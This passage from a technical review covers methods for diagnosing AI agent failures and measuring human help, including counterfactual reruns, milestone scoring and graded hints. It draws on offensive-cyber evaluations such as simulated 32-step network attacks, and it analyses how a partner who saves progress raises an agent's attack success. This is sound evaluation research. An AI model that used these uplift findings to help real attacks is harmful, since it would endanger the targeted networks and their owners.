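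*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first failure from which the agent never recovers, which may come after other failures. In one run from the Who&When dataset, the system got past the labelled mistake by handing the work from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. It got stuck only later, after inventing a file path.

The AgentRx software writes checks based on the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run so far. For example, it might check that the number of products an agent reports matches the number in the tool's response. An AI judge then receives the failed checks and the log. The table shows how often the judge, GPT-5, named the same step as the human annotators across 170 failed runs.

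| Source of the runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Judge with AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash (diagnosing cloud service incidents) | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Two earlier failure datasets (mixed tasks) | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

For each group, the last column gives the best result from several versions of the method, so it somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Even so, the judge missed the annotated step in most of the longer runs.

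AgentRx also assigns each root cause to one of nine categories. Like the transcript studies of long tasks, it has no category for missing domain knowledge. In three of the four groups, about a third of the root causes were misinterpretations of a tool's output, which could come from carelessness or from not understanding the subject.

When logs are very long, judges also tend to settle on a plausible explanation before they have read all the evidence. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failed runs with logs of about 286,000 tokens each. After the judge's first answer, they asked it three more times to challenge that answer and look for evidence it hadn't read. Claude Opus 4.8's score for classifying the first consequential mistake rose from 0.47 to 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.48 when it was just asked to reconsider. GPT-5.5 improved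 from 0.36 to 0.57 with either instruction, so telling the judge to look for unread evidence isn't always what helps.

On short logs, the extra requests often made judges abandon correct answers. Finding the exact location also remained difficult. The best score was 24% on a test that required finding the earliest harmful passage in a long research run.

### Changing the suspected step

All these scores measure agreement with someone's reading of a log. Who&When defines a decisive mistake by what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but its annotators only imagined the alternative, as did those for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026). Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about what in a run's history made an agent fail needs experimental evidence.

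Such an experiment treats the attribution as a hypothesis:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's history to the point just before the suspected step.
2. Replace that step with a corrected one, and change nothing else.
3. Let the same agent continue several times, because its behaviour varies by chance.
4. Do the same number of runs with the original step left in place.
5. Compare the two success rates.

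The runs with the original step are the control. If the agent succeeds in three of five runs with the correction and three of five without it, the runs provide no evidence that the suspected step caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if even one of several replacements leads to success, but an unreliable agent could sometimes succeed by luck.

Ma and colleagues tested hypotheses about multi-agent systems by editing a plan or an instruction and rerunning the system three times. They considered a hypothesis validated if at least two reruns succeeded, and refuted if the agents followed the edit but got no further. Of 99 hypotheses about general assistant tasks from Who&When, they validated 16%, partly validated 5% and refuted 21%. The validation rule doesn't include control runs, so some of the successes could be due to luck.

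One refuted hypothesis was that a browsing agent's run failed because the agent didn't find a file. The agent had already opened that file, and when it was told to open the file, it did so and the run still failed.

The other 58% were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction. The browsing agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page and could not process PDFs. Once the researchers fixed both problems, their edits could solve three of the inconclusive cases, so the original failures were weak evidence of what the model knew.

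*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested diagnoses against a control, using 62 runs in which small models had consistently failed at simulated office work for an online retailer. A diagnosing model read each run and proposed one replacement action, and the original agent then continued from there on its own, five separate times. The best of 13 diagnosing models raised the success rate by an average of 51 percentage points over the control, though there were five failures that no model could repair.

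The replacement action couldn't include advice, so after a successful repair the agent completed the rest of the task itself. Many of these agents were one action away from success. They may still have failed because they lacked knowledge, since the replacement action could have supplied missing information, for instance by opening a memo they had overlooked. A successful repair may also come well after the original cause of the failure.

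### Labels against measured drops

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared judges' labels with measurements. They let a coding agent continue from many points in each of 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, and used the results to estimate its chance of success from each point. A step that contributed to the failure should lower that chance.

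Four OpenAI models read the same runs and named the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most, and at 66% of the steps they named, it didn't fall at all. A human annotator may have done little better, since the chance of success didn't fall at 5 of the 10 annotated steps tested. The two newest models also found a mistake in 8 out of 10 successful runs.

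The largest drop in the chance of success usually came early. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit, typically when the agent read some code and adopted a wrong diagnosis. Judges tended to choose the later step where the agent stated that diagnosis or acted on it. In 30 runs, the chance of success fell over many steps, and no single step accounted for most of the loss. Even with hundreds of continuations, the full procedure found the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time in simulations.

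This method requires an agent that sometimes succeeds. Shen and colleagues used tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts, and only 21 of their 150 tasks qualified. If an agent never succeeds, its chance of success is zero from the start and cannot fall. Gemini 3 Pro's 13 failed attack simulations could be such a case. In such cases, an evaluator would have to supply a correct step, as Canale and Soulis did, and see how much further the agent gets.

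A restored run can also look identical to the original but continue differently. In one test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states in a setting where tools sometimes failed at random. All the restored states appeared identical to the originals, but 9 led to different continuations when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 did when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states left out the position of the random number generator. Five copies of each state agreed, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The differences never changed the final result in this test, but they might in others.

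Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators made each one by inserting an error into a successful run, and kept only the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is known, but the inserted errors may not resemble those agents make on their own.

### A slip or missing knowledge

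Even a perfect experiment of this kind can show which step mattered but not why the agent took it. Suppose an agent compares students' marks before and after a course, and uses a statistical test for two separate groups instead of one for paired measurements. Replacing the command would fix the run whether the model doesn't know the difference between the tests or has forgotten that the marks come from the same students. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a review of 90 studies that a detailed log doesn't necessarily contain enough evidence for a diagnosis.

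The rest of the run may help identify the cause. If the agent chose the paired test for a similar comparison earlier, it probably knows the difference between paired and unpaired tests, unless it was copying an example from its instructions.

The evaluator can also ask the model in a new conversation how to analyse the data, without naming either test. Asking the agent after the run to justify its command is less informative, because it may make up a reason.

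Investigators can also restore the moment before the command and let the agent choose again. If it picks the paired test in 15 out of 20 attempts, it probably isn't just guessing, since a coin toss would do that well only about 2% of the time. If it picks the wrong test every time, it may lack the knowledge, or something earlier in its context may be misleading it. The new conversation can help separate these explanations because it leaves out the earlier context.

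The evaluator could then compare two kinds of help at the same step, reminding the agent to reread the description of the data or telling it which statistical test to use. If the reminder is enough, the agent had an execution deficit that a partner with no knowledge of statistics could have fixed. If the agent succeeds only when told which test to use, missing knowledge is more likely.

Models can also fail to apply knowledge to their own work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took a model's own wrong claims in maths and logic problems and attributed them, word for word, to another source, such as a user or a tool. The rate of explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. The models evidently knew enough to reject many claims they had let stand as their own. However, a model can often check a maths claim by working it out again. A false belief about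 virology might be harder to check this way and so survive the same change of source.

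## Scoring by milestones and restarting from correct states

Finding the one wrong step that ruined a run is slow, and often no single step caused the failure. Evaluators can avoid this search by dividing the task into stages before any run begins, each ending at a milestone, an intermediate result they can check. They can give the agent partial credit for each milestone it reaches, or start it at a later stage with the earlier ones already done correctly.

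### Partial credit

A pass rate gives all agents that fail a task the same score, however far they got. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues tested ten models on ten security challenges in which an agent must gain full control of a target computer. No agent completed any of the challenges in preliminary tests, so they divided each challenge into checkpoints, based on a published solution, and scored the share that each agent reached. The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, averaged 35%, and the weakest averaged 5%.

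A person or an AI model still has to decide from the log whether the agent reached a checkpoint. Human raters agreed well with each other (0.82 out of 1, corrected for chance). When one AI model summarised the log and another judged the summary, the best pair's agreement with the human raters was 0.72. But with one of the three summarising models, agreement was below chance whichever model judged the summaries.

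Al-Kaswan and colleagues attribute many of the failures to poor planning, weak use of memory and failure to adapt, rather than missing domain knowledge. The agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps. After that, many repeated failing commands, started over, or redid work because they hadn't saved the results. This diagnosis is plausible, but the checkpoint scores don't test it. The agents did worst on challenges with less common attack paths, which missing knowledge of the techniques would also explain.

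Partial credit also depends on the order of the stages. An agent that can't do the first stage scores zero even if it could do all the others.

### A 32-step attack

UK AISI uses partial credit to track progress on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for it. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) scores each run by the share of steps completed, which tends to rise with the number of tokens the agent may use.

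Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* from April 2026. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10. Two Chinese open models later did not get as far, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

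| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The average includes both complete and incomplete runs. The April version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Kimi K3's nine incomplete runs averaged about 15. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps in the same comparison, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

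The steps also differ in difficulty. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models on cyber tasks, scores the difficulty of each step separately. In its worked example, a ten-step attack, the hardest step scores 3.4 and a later one only 0.8. An agent that completes 22 of 32 steps might therefore have done most of the difficult work or very little of it. Irregular gives planning a single score for the whole attack because planning connects the steps.

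Step counts also don't show why an agent stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its data don't show whether such a stall comes from too little cyber skill or an inability to sustain a long plan.

Cooling Tower, a second AISI range, simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Starting the model after those sections would have tested that skill directly. The May version completed the whole range in 3 of 10 runs.

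AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved the hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to success. This makes it more realistic, but milestones are harder to define because the evaluators don't know in advance which route an agent will take.

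### Multiplying the stages

If an agent must reach the milestones in a fixed order, its chance of finishing the task is the product of its chances of reaching each milestone after reaching the earlier ones. An evaluator can estimate each chance by starting the agent from a state where the earlier milestones are complete.

Google DeepMind used this method in 2024 on tasks that test whether a model could, for example, set up its own infrastructure. The researchers filled in the earlier stages with human-written solutions. If an agent could not pass a stage at all, an expert helped it, and the researchers measured the help in bits. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and re-analyses the method.

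The method is useful when success is rare. Suppose a task has two stages and the agent passes each with probability 1/20, so it finishes with probability 1/400. In 100 full runs, the evaluator has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. About 95 of the runs fail at the first stage and give no information about the second. If each stage takes half as long as the full task, the evaluator could run each stage 100 times in about the same total time. Multiplying the two measured pass rates then gives an estimate of the full-task success rate with a variance about 9.5 times lower than the estimate from full runs.

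Agents can have the same overall rate but very different weaknesses, as agents A and B do. The separate rates for each stage show which stage a partner would have to do.

### When the order doesn't hold

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks involving programming, logic and maths, mostly with GPT-4o. They ran the agent 100 times on each full task and on each stage. The milestone estimates were accurate when they counted a full run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order. The measured success rate then fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for only one task.

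When every run with the right final answer counted as a success, the measured rate was above the interval for seven of the ten tasks. In one task, calculating quantities of a refrigerant, the milestone estimate was 56%. The agent passed all the milestones in order in 58% of full runs but got the right answer in 91%.

The agents had found routes that the milestones didn't allow for. An agent can do stages in a different order, skip one, or guess its result. One milestone was a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. The researchers had chosen tasks whose stages depended closely on each other, so they expect larger errors on realistic tasks. Someone debugging a large program, for example, can often fix the faults in any order.

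For a dangerous task, this error is unsafe because the estimate understates the agent's ability. The method works best when the steps have only one sensible order, as when an agent must install a program before creating an account in it.

### Where the starting state comes from

An evaluator can write the starting state for a later stage by hand or take it from one of the agent's own successful runs. Højmark and colleagues mostly used states from successful runs, because their early trials had shown that human-written states could make the estimate too high or too low. A person's work may make the next stage easier because it is tidier than anything the agent would produce, or harder if, for instance, the person organised the files in a way the agent doesn't expect.

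The size of the effect is clearest in the one task where the estimate was wrong even with the milestones in order. The agent had to change a program, run it, and change it again based on the output. Only 7 of 100 attempts passed the first stage, and all seven left poor code behind. Starting the second stage from that code gave an estimated overall success rate of about 0.1%, compared with 4.3% when starting from a human-written solution. The agent completed only 1 of 100 full runs, which is too few successes to tell which estimate was closer.

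### What a record of failures rules out

Sometimes an agent fails every attempt at every stage, as two Gemini 1.0 models each did on a four-stage DeepMind task with ten attempts per stage. DeepMind's upper bound on the chance that one full run would succeed was less than 1 in 2,700.

But a real attacker could try many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what this record implies about a long series of attempts. If the agent's success rate were 8.8% at every stage, 40 failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time (0.912^40), so the record can't rule out that rate at 97.5% confidence. At that rate, the agent would get through all four stages without a failure about once in 16,600 tries.

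The risk then depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record is enough to show that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts, where each try at a single stage counts as one attempt. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps the stages it has completed, the same record is enough to show this for only 10 attempts.

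This difference matters for uplift, because a person can save the work after each successful stage. At 8.8% per stage, an agent that always starts over needs about 18,200 attempts on average to finish. With a partner who saves its progress, it needs about 45. The partner doesn't have to know how to do any of the stages, but must recognise when one has succeeded.

The saved progress can also come from another AI model. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on what a different model had achieved.

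Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues emphasise that their limits hold only under strong assumptions. The agent must have no other route to the goal. Its chance of passing a stage must stay within the same limit whatever happened earlier, so attempts can't all succeed for some shared reason. It must also succeed no more often from states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones. The record of failures doesn't test this last assumption, and the conflicting estimates for the program-changing task suggest that it could easily be false.

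### How to read a restart

A restart can help explain a failure even if the evaluator doesn't need an overall probability. Suppose an agent fails the fourth stage of a full run, and the evaluator restarts it from a correct version of the first three.

| Result of the restarts | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent usually succeeds | Something carried forward from the earlier stages caused the failure | The starting state supplied missing knowledge |
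| The agent fails every time | The problem lies in the fourth stage | The starting state is confusing, or the task is faulty |
| The agent succeeds sometimes | The agent can do the stage but does it unreliably | The agent is guessing |

Zhao's calculation experiment gave the first result, when Qwen3-8B's error rate recovered after it restarted halfway from the correct number.

A restart usually gives the agent a short history and an unspent budget as well as a correct state, so success afterward doesn't show why the original run failed. To separate these factors, the evaluator could correct the state but keep the long history, then shorten the history but leave the state uncorrected. If correcting the state is enough, an earlier mistake caused the failure, whereas if the agent succeeds only with the short history, the cause was lost context.

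Repeated failure is also weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seems. After ten failures in a row, the agent's success rate at that stage could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. An agent can fail every time because it always misuses a program, even if it knows how to do the task.

Restarting from a correct state can also give the agent knowledge that it lacked. Suppose an agent has to work out why the plants in a greenhouse are wilting and then draw up a treatment plan. In full runs it blames the watering, and its plans fail. To start it at the second stage, an evaluator has to tell it that the cause is a fungus, and it then writes a good plan. If the agent didn't know how to recognise the fungus, the original failure was a knowledge deficit, even though its success once the earlier error was gone might suggest an execution deficit.

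The evaluator should restart the agent both at the stage where the error began and at the stage where the run failed, then compare the results. If the agent still misdiagnoses the plants when that is its only job, with a short history and clear instructions, missing knowledge becomes a more likely explanation.

### Restarting just after a mistake

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) test whether a model can repair a mistake that is left in place. They collected 129 mistakes that agents made in customer service tasks and tasks using simulated apps. They restored the state and history from just after each mistake and let other models continue, varying how much they told the model about what had gone wrong.

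The study covered 12 models and 5,760 continuations. A full recovery required the model to correct the mistake, avoid damaging anything else and finish the task. In tasks with a live simulated customer, the model also had to tell the customer about the mistake and follow company policy. GPT-6.1-sol, the best model, attempted 75 of the 129 cases.

| What the model learned | All models: corrected | All models: fully recovered | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: fully recovered |
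|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| An earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Which action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| What the action changed and how to repair it | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

Some of these failures were unavoidable. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues looked for a repair for every mistake. They found one for 57 mistakes, proved that none existed for 15, and couldn't determine whether the other 57 were repairable. Of the mistakes with a known repair, 12 were never corrected by any model.

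Pointing out the wrong action hardly helped most models, even though they could see what they had inherited in the history. The repair guidance helped more, but it combined a diagnosis with instructions, so we can't tell which of the two the models had lacked. The guidance could have taught them how to undo the action, or just prompted them to use what they could already see.

Correcting the mistake often wasn't enough for a full recovery either. In 18 of the cases, the researchers gave the models the exact repair commands. The models then corrected the mistake 14 percentage points more often than with the repair guidance, but fully recovered only 3 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of these runs evidently had further problems.

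The reverse also happened in the simulated apps, where 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the original task's test left the mistake in place. In some cases, a duplicate payment remained. An evaluator who scored only the final result would have missed the damage.

These results suggest that a partner who only notices that something has gone wrong would do little to help most of these models. A partner who personally fixes the mistake might help more, but the fix may not last. In 20 of the 180 runs where the researchers' software corrected the mistake before the model continued, the model undid the correction at least once.

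## Measuring how much human help an agent needs

Evaluators can let a person help during a run and record what the person does. This measures how much correction the agent needs to finish the task, which pass rates and milestone scores don't show.

### Counting interventions and steps

A person intervenes in a run when they correct, inform or redirect the agent. The simplest measure of help is the number of interventions, and another is the share of steps the person takes.

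In *CowPilot*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded both with a browser extension. The agent proposes an action, such as clicking a link, and carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. The user can take over at any time, do as many steps as they like, and hand control back. Three of the researchers used the extension on 27 web tasks.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 48% | 4% |
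| Success with a person | 95% | 81% |
| Interventions per task | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Steps per task taken by the person | 1.14 of 7.50 | 4.15 of 8.92 |

The helpers intervened 1.6 times as often with Llama as with GPT-4o, but they took 3.6 times as many steps because each intervention lasted longer. An evaluator who counted only interventions would miss that people did almost half of Llama's work.

Neither measure shows what the agents lacked. The helpers completed 89% of the tasks when they worked alone, so they could supply almost anything an agent was missing. They often stepped in to correct mistakes that anyone could correct, such as when an agent kept repeating an invalid action or clicked "Customers" instead of "Orders" while looking for an order.

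The counts also depend on how patient the helper is. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) used the same extension to collect data from users who could step in whenever they liked. An impatient user might interrupt an agent that was about to correct itself. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent doing simulated crafting tasks received help after a set number of failures. On one task, raising that number from one to three cut human participation from nearly 30% to 10% for the same agent.

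### Help measured in bits

Google DeepMind measures an expert's help in bits with a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes N possible next messages. The evaluators remove duplicates and rank the rest by the probability the model assigns them. An expert then reads down the list and picks the first message they expect to make progress.

The expert supplies log2(i(i+1)) bits of information by picking the message in position i. The formula comes from giving position i a probability of 1/(i(i+1)), which is 1/2 for the first message, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list. A choice with probability p carries −log2(p) bits, so the expert supplies more information by choosing a message further down.

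Suppose an agent needs four steps and the expert picks positions 1, 1, 3 and 1. These picks count as 1, 1, 3.6 and 1 bits of help, or about 6.6 bits in total. Multiplying the probabilities of these picks gives 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/96, which is the method's estimate of the chance that the agent would complete the task alone.

In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about DeepMind's work, Phuong (2024) explained that the team wanted a measure that changes gradually, so that evaluators could plot it over time and predict when models would pass a test they currently fail.

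The expert can only choose among the model's own proposals, so the model could produce every step in a successful run. But it may have lacked the judgement to choose those steps itself. Choosing the third message counts as 3.6 bits of help whether the first two contained typing errors or plausible but mistaken science, though only an expert could reject the mistaken science.

Højmark and colleagues, who also tested milestone estimates, showed that the number of bits can't be converted into a success rate. Even the first message counts as one bit, so every step, however easy, at least halves the estimated success rate. Adding ten trivial steps would divide the estimate by at least 1,024 while barely changing the agent's real chance of success. An easy task with many steps can therefore require as many bits as a hard task with few, so no formula can give the right success rate for both tasks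 from the number of bits alone.

One task was to submit the number 1, then repeatedly double it and submit the result. The agent completed it 96% of the time, but the expert best-of-N estimate of its success rate was 0.4%. Eight first choices in a row would produce about the same estimate (1/256).

### The Expert Completion Ratio

Højmark and colleagues proposed a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio. The model again writes N messages at each step, but the evaluators keep the duplicates. The expert counts how many of the messages would make progress, then continues the run from the best one. If 9 out of 10 messages would make progress at the first step and 5 out of 10 at the second, the estimated success rate is roughly 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. A step where almost every message would make progress now barely lowers the estimate.

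They compared both methods with the agent's measured success rate on ten tasks, using ten messages per step and averaging over three expert-guided runs. Here are five of the tasks:

| Task | Measured success | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |
| Analysing a file of food sales | 73% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Calculating quantities of a refrigerant | 58% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
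| Debugging a program and using its output | 30% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Changing a program, running it and changing it again | 1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Expert best-of-N made the hardest task look easier than the simplest one. The Expert Completion Ratio came within 10 percentage points of the measured rate on eight of the ten tasks but was far too low on the refrigerant task.

The new method relies on two doubtful assumptions. First, it assumes the agent will fail the task after any message that doesn't make progress. The agent might have recovered later, so this makes the estimate too low. Second, it assumes the other promising messages would have led to equally good positions. Because the expert always continues from the best message, later steps may look easier than they would be for the agent alone, which makes the estimate too high.

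The measured rates in the table count a run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. When any run with the right final answer counted as a success, the Expert Completion Ratio was too low on eight of the ten tasks. Both methods also depend on which expert does the judging. The new method has had little testing on tasks where success is very rare, which matter most for dangerous capabilities.

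### Hints of increasing strength

A helper who reacts to the agent gives different help in every run. Evaluators can avoid this by writing hints in advance, from weak to strong, and finding the weakest one that lets the agent succeed.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) divided 40 professional capture-the-flag tasks into questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the flaw. It tested eight models with and without these questions, which raised the success rates of four models, lowered those of three and made no difference to one. GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%. These changes could easily be due to chance, because each model had one attempt per task and a single task was worth 2.5 percentage points. Models also had 15 steps for an unguided task, but up to five steps for each question in a guided one.

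The questions also gave away answers. In one run, GPT-4o failed to identify the file with the flaw, the next question named that file, and the model then found the flag. On the hardest task, which took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, the questions pointed to the type of attack, but no model could carry it out. The attack required several insights about cryptography, so a model given its name could still lack most of the necessary knowledge.

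For ChatGPT agent's release in July 2025, OpenAI tested models on two simulated attacks with three levels of help: only the goal and initial access, a rough plan as well, or partial code for the solution. No model solved either attack with just the goal or the plan, but o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent reliably solved both with the code. With the plan, they reliably reached the login details in the larger attack but couldn't work out how to take control of the server, so poor planning was not the only obstacle. The result with code doesn't identify the other obstacles, because the code supplies both the technique and its execution.

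A month later, in its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini was the first model to solve the larger attack, though only with the plan. It did better than the larger gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI said was likely because the larger model usually stopped sooner. The smaller model probably didn't know more about network security, so the difference seems to be in execution.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later passed the same scenario in tests for which OpenAI listed no hints. OpenAI said a main reason for the model's gains in cybersecurity was that it worked better on long tasks. The plan may therefore have partly made up for weak execution in the earlier models, although the newer model could also have known more.

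The kind of information that helps an agent can also point to its weakness. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find flaws in web applications. They first gave the agents only the application's address, then added the pages that contained flaws, and then the type of each flaw. GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of the flaws with the address alone and 33.0% with all the information. Naming the pages raised success by up to 21.8 percentage points, depending on the agent. The researchers concluded that agents failed mostly because they didn't explore far enough. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the start, but only 11% of those six interactions away.

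A hint about where to look could make up for careless exploration or for not knowing where such flaws tend to be. A real partner could give that hint only if they already knew where the flaw was. Even when told the page and the type of flaw, GPT-5.5 failed two thirds of the time.

Hints can contain so much of the solution that success says little about the agent's own ability. In *CyberGym* (2025), an agent must write an input that triggers a known flaw in a program. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of tasks with only the program's code and about 9% when it also had a description of the flaw. Adding the output from a crash, and then the developers' fix, raised its success rate much further. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) used only the description, because the two stronger hints leak parts of the solution.

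Stronger hints don't always lead to better results, at least in single runs. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports a test on four flaws in a university's network that human testers had found and an agent had missed. The researchers gave the agent five levels of hints, with one attempt at each level. The agent found every flaw at least once. However, it found one flaw with the strongest and third-strongest hints but missed it with the second-strongest, probably by chance.

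The researchers concluded that the agent had trouble recognising flaws, not exploiting them. That would be a knowledge deficit if the agent didn't know what the flaws look like. But they also noticed that it tended to move on after finding a less serious flaw on the same machine, so a partner who told it to keep looking might have helped without knowing anything about security.

### Why the kind of help matters more

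Counting the corrections an agent needs can be misleading. Agents A and B each finish about 7.7% of their 50-step tasks. Suppose an expert partner corrects every wrong step. Agent A gets 5% of its steps wrong, so it needs 2.5 corrections per task on average. Agent B needs only about one, almost always on the step that requires specialist knowledge. By this count, B needs less help than A, although a novice is far more useful to A.

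Equally short hints can require different amounts of expertise. A partner needs none to say "Your file path is wrong" if the computer has just displayed an error message. "Use a different method" may give away the whole answer, as it does if the agent comparing students' marks has only two statistical tests to choose from. The partner has to know enough statistics to say this at the right moment.

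Some interventions give the agent no information about the task. *CyberGym* found that o4-mini often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which contributed to its low score. A user could have confirmed each time without knowing what the agent was doing.

Broad categories hide these differences. *Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2025) groups every challenge that GPT-4o solved with extra information under "Solved with Additional Assistance". Its example is telling the model that the right file has a 7 in its name. Someone could give this hint without understanding security, but only if they had already found the file. *Interaction as Intelligence Part II* (2025), which describes people supervising agents on long research tasks, distinguishes between pointing out mistakes, giving strategic advice and supplying prior knowledge. These categories are more informative, but the first still covers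 both a misspelt name and a false assumption about chemistry.

Evaluators could instead code each intervention by what the helper needed to know:

| What the helper needed | Example | Who could give this help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Yes, carry on" | Anyone |
| Attention | "That file path is wrong" | Anyone who reads the error message |
| General skill | "Save each result before you start the next" | Someone with experience of similar projects |
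| Subject knowledge | "These are the same students, so use a paired test" | Someone trained in statistics |
| The solution | "The fault is in this file" | Someone who has already found the fault |

The code for each intervention should cover noticing the problem as well as fixing it. If a message combines several kinds of help, the most demanding one should determine the code. Help from an expert should not be coded as expert help if it doesn't require expertise, such as correcting a file path.

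The people coding the interventions will sometimes disagree, and specialists may forget how much of what seems obvious to them comes from training. Evaluators could check the codes by showing people without subject knowledge the agent's run up to the point of each intervention and asking what they would do. If most of them spot the problem and suggest a correction that works, the intervention didn't require expertise.

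### Finding the least help that works

If an agent succeeds after six interventions, it might have succeeded with fewer, because the helper may have stepped in too early or said more than necessary. The observed count is therefore only an upper limit on the help the agent needed in that run.

To get closer to the minimum help an agent needs, an evaluator could restore the run to the point just before an intervention and try weaker help. The evaluator would start with control runs without help, then try a message to carry on, a general reminder to check the last step, a specific correction that requires no expertise, and finally subject knowledge. The evaluator would stop at the weakest help that reaches a success rate chosen beforehand, such as 8 out of 10.

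The evaluator should also test whether each intervention is necessary by leaving it out and running the rest of the task again. Removing interventions one at a time can miss cases where either of two would have been enough. Testing every combination of six interventions would take 64 sets of runs and would still miss help that nobody had thought of, such as a better hint that might replace three of the six.

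A single minimum amount of help would also hide a trade-off, since an agent might succeed with either five simple corrections or one piece of expert advice. It is more useful to allow unlimited help that requires no expertise, then find the least subject knowledge the agent must still be given to succeed. If it needs none, it probably failed on its own because of poor execution.

An agent that seems to need some subject knowledge might have succeeded with a simpler hint that the evaluator didn't try. This matters when a developer argues that a model is safe because it needs a lot of help. OpenAI made part of this argument about gpt-5-thinking-mini, saying it needed "a nontrivial amount of aid" to solve most of the scenarios. The tests compared a rough plan with no plan, so they don't show whether a weaker hint would have been enough.

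## Results that changed with better scaffolds, tools and budgets

An evaluator can rerun the same model with a different scaffold or budget instead of adding a human helper. The model's weights, which encode what it learned in training, stay the same. So if the model fails with one scaffold and succeeds with another, the first failure did not come from missing knowledge, unless the new scaffold supplied that knowledge.

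Some changes, such as a longer time limit, clearly give an agent no new facts about virology. But a new tool may contain its author's expertise, a new prompt may contain a hint, and a second model adds its own knowledge. Extra attempts give the agent more chances to guess right. Further training changes the weights, so it could teach the model something new.

### Early reversals in security tests

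In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark on which every language model tested did badly. CyberSecEval 2 concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. In its tests on memory flaws, models received a program's source code and had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning or testing anything.

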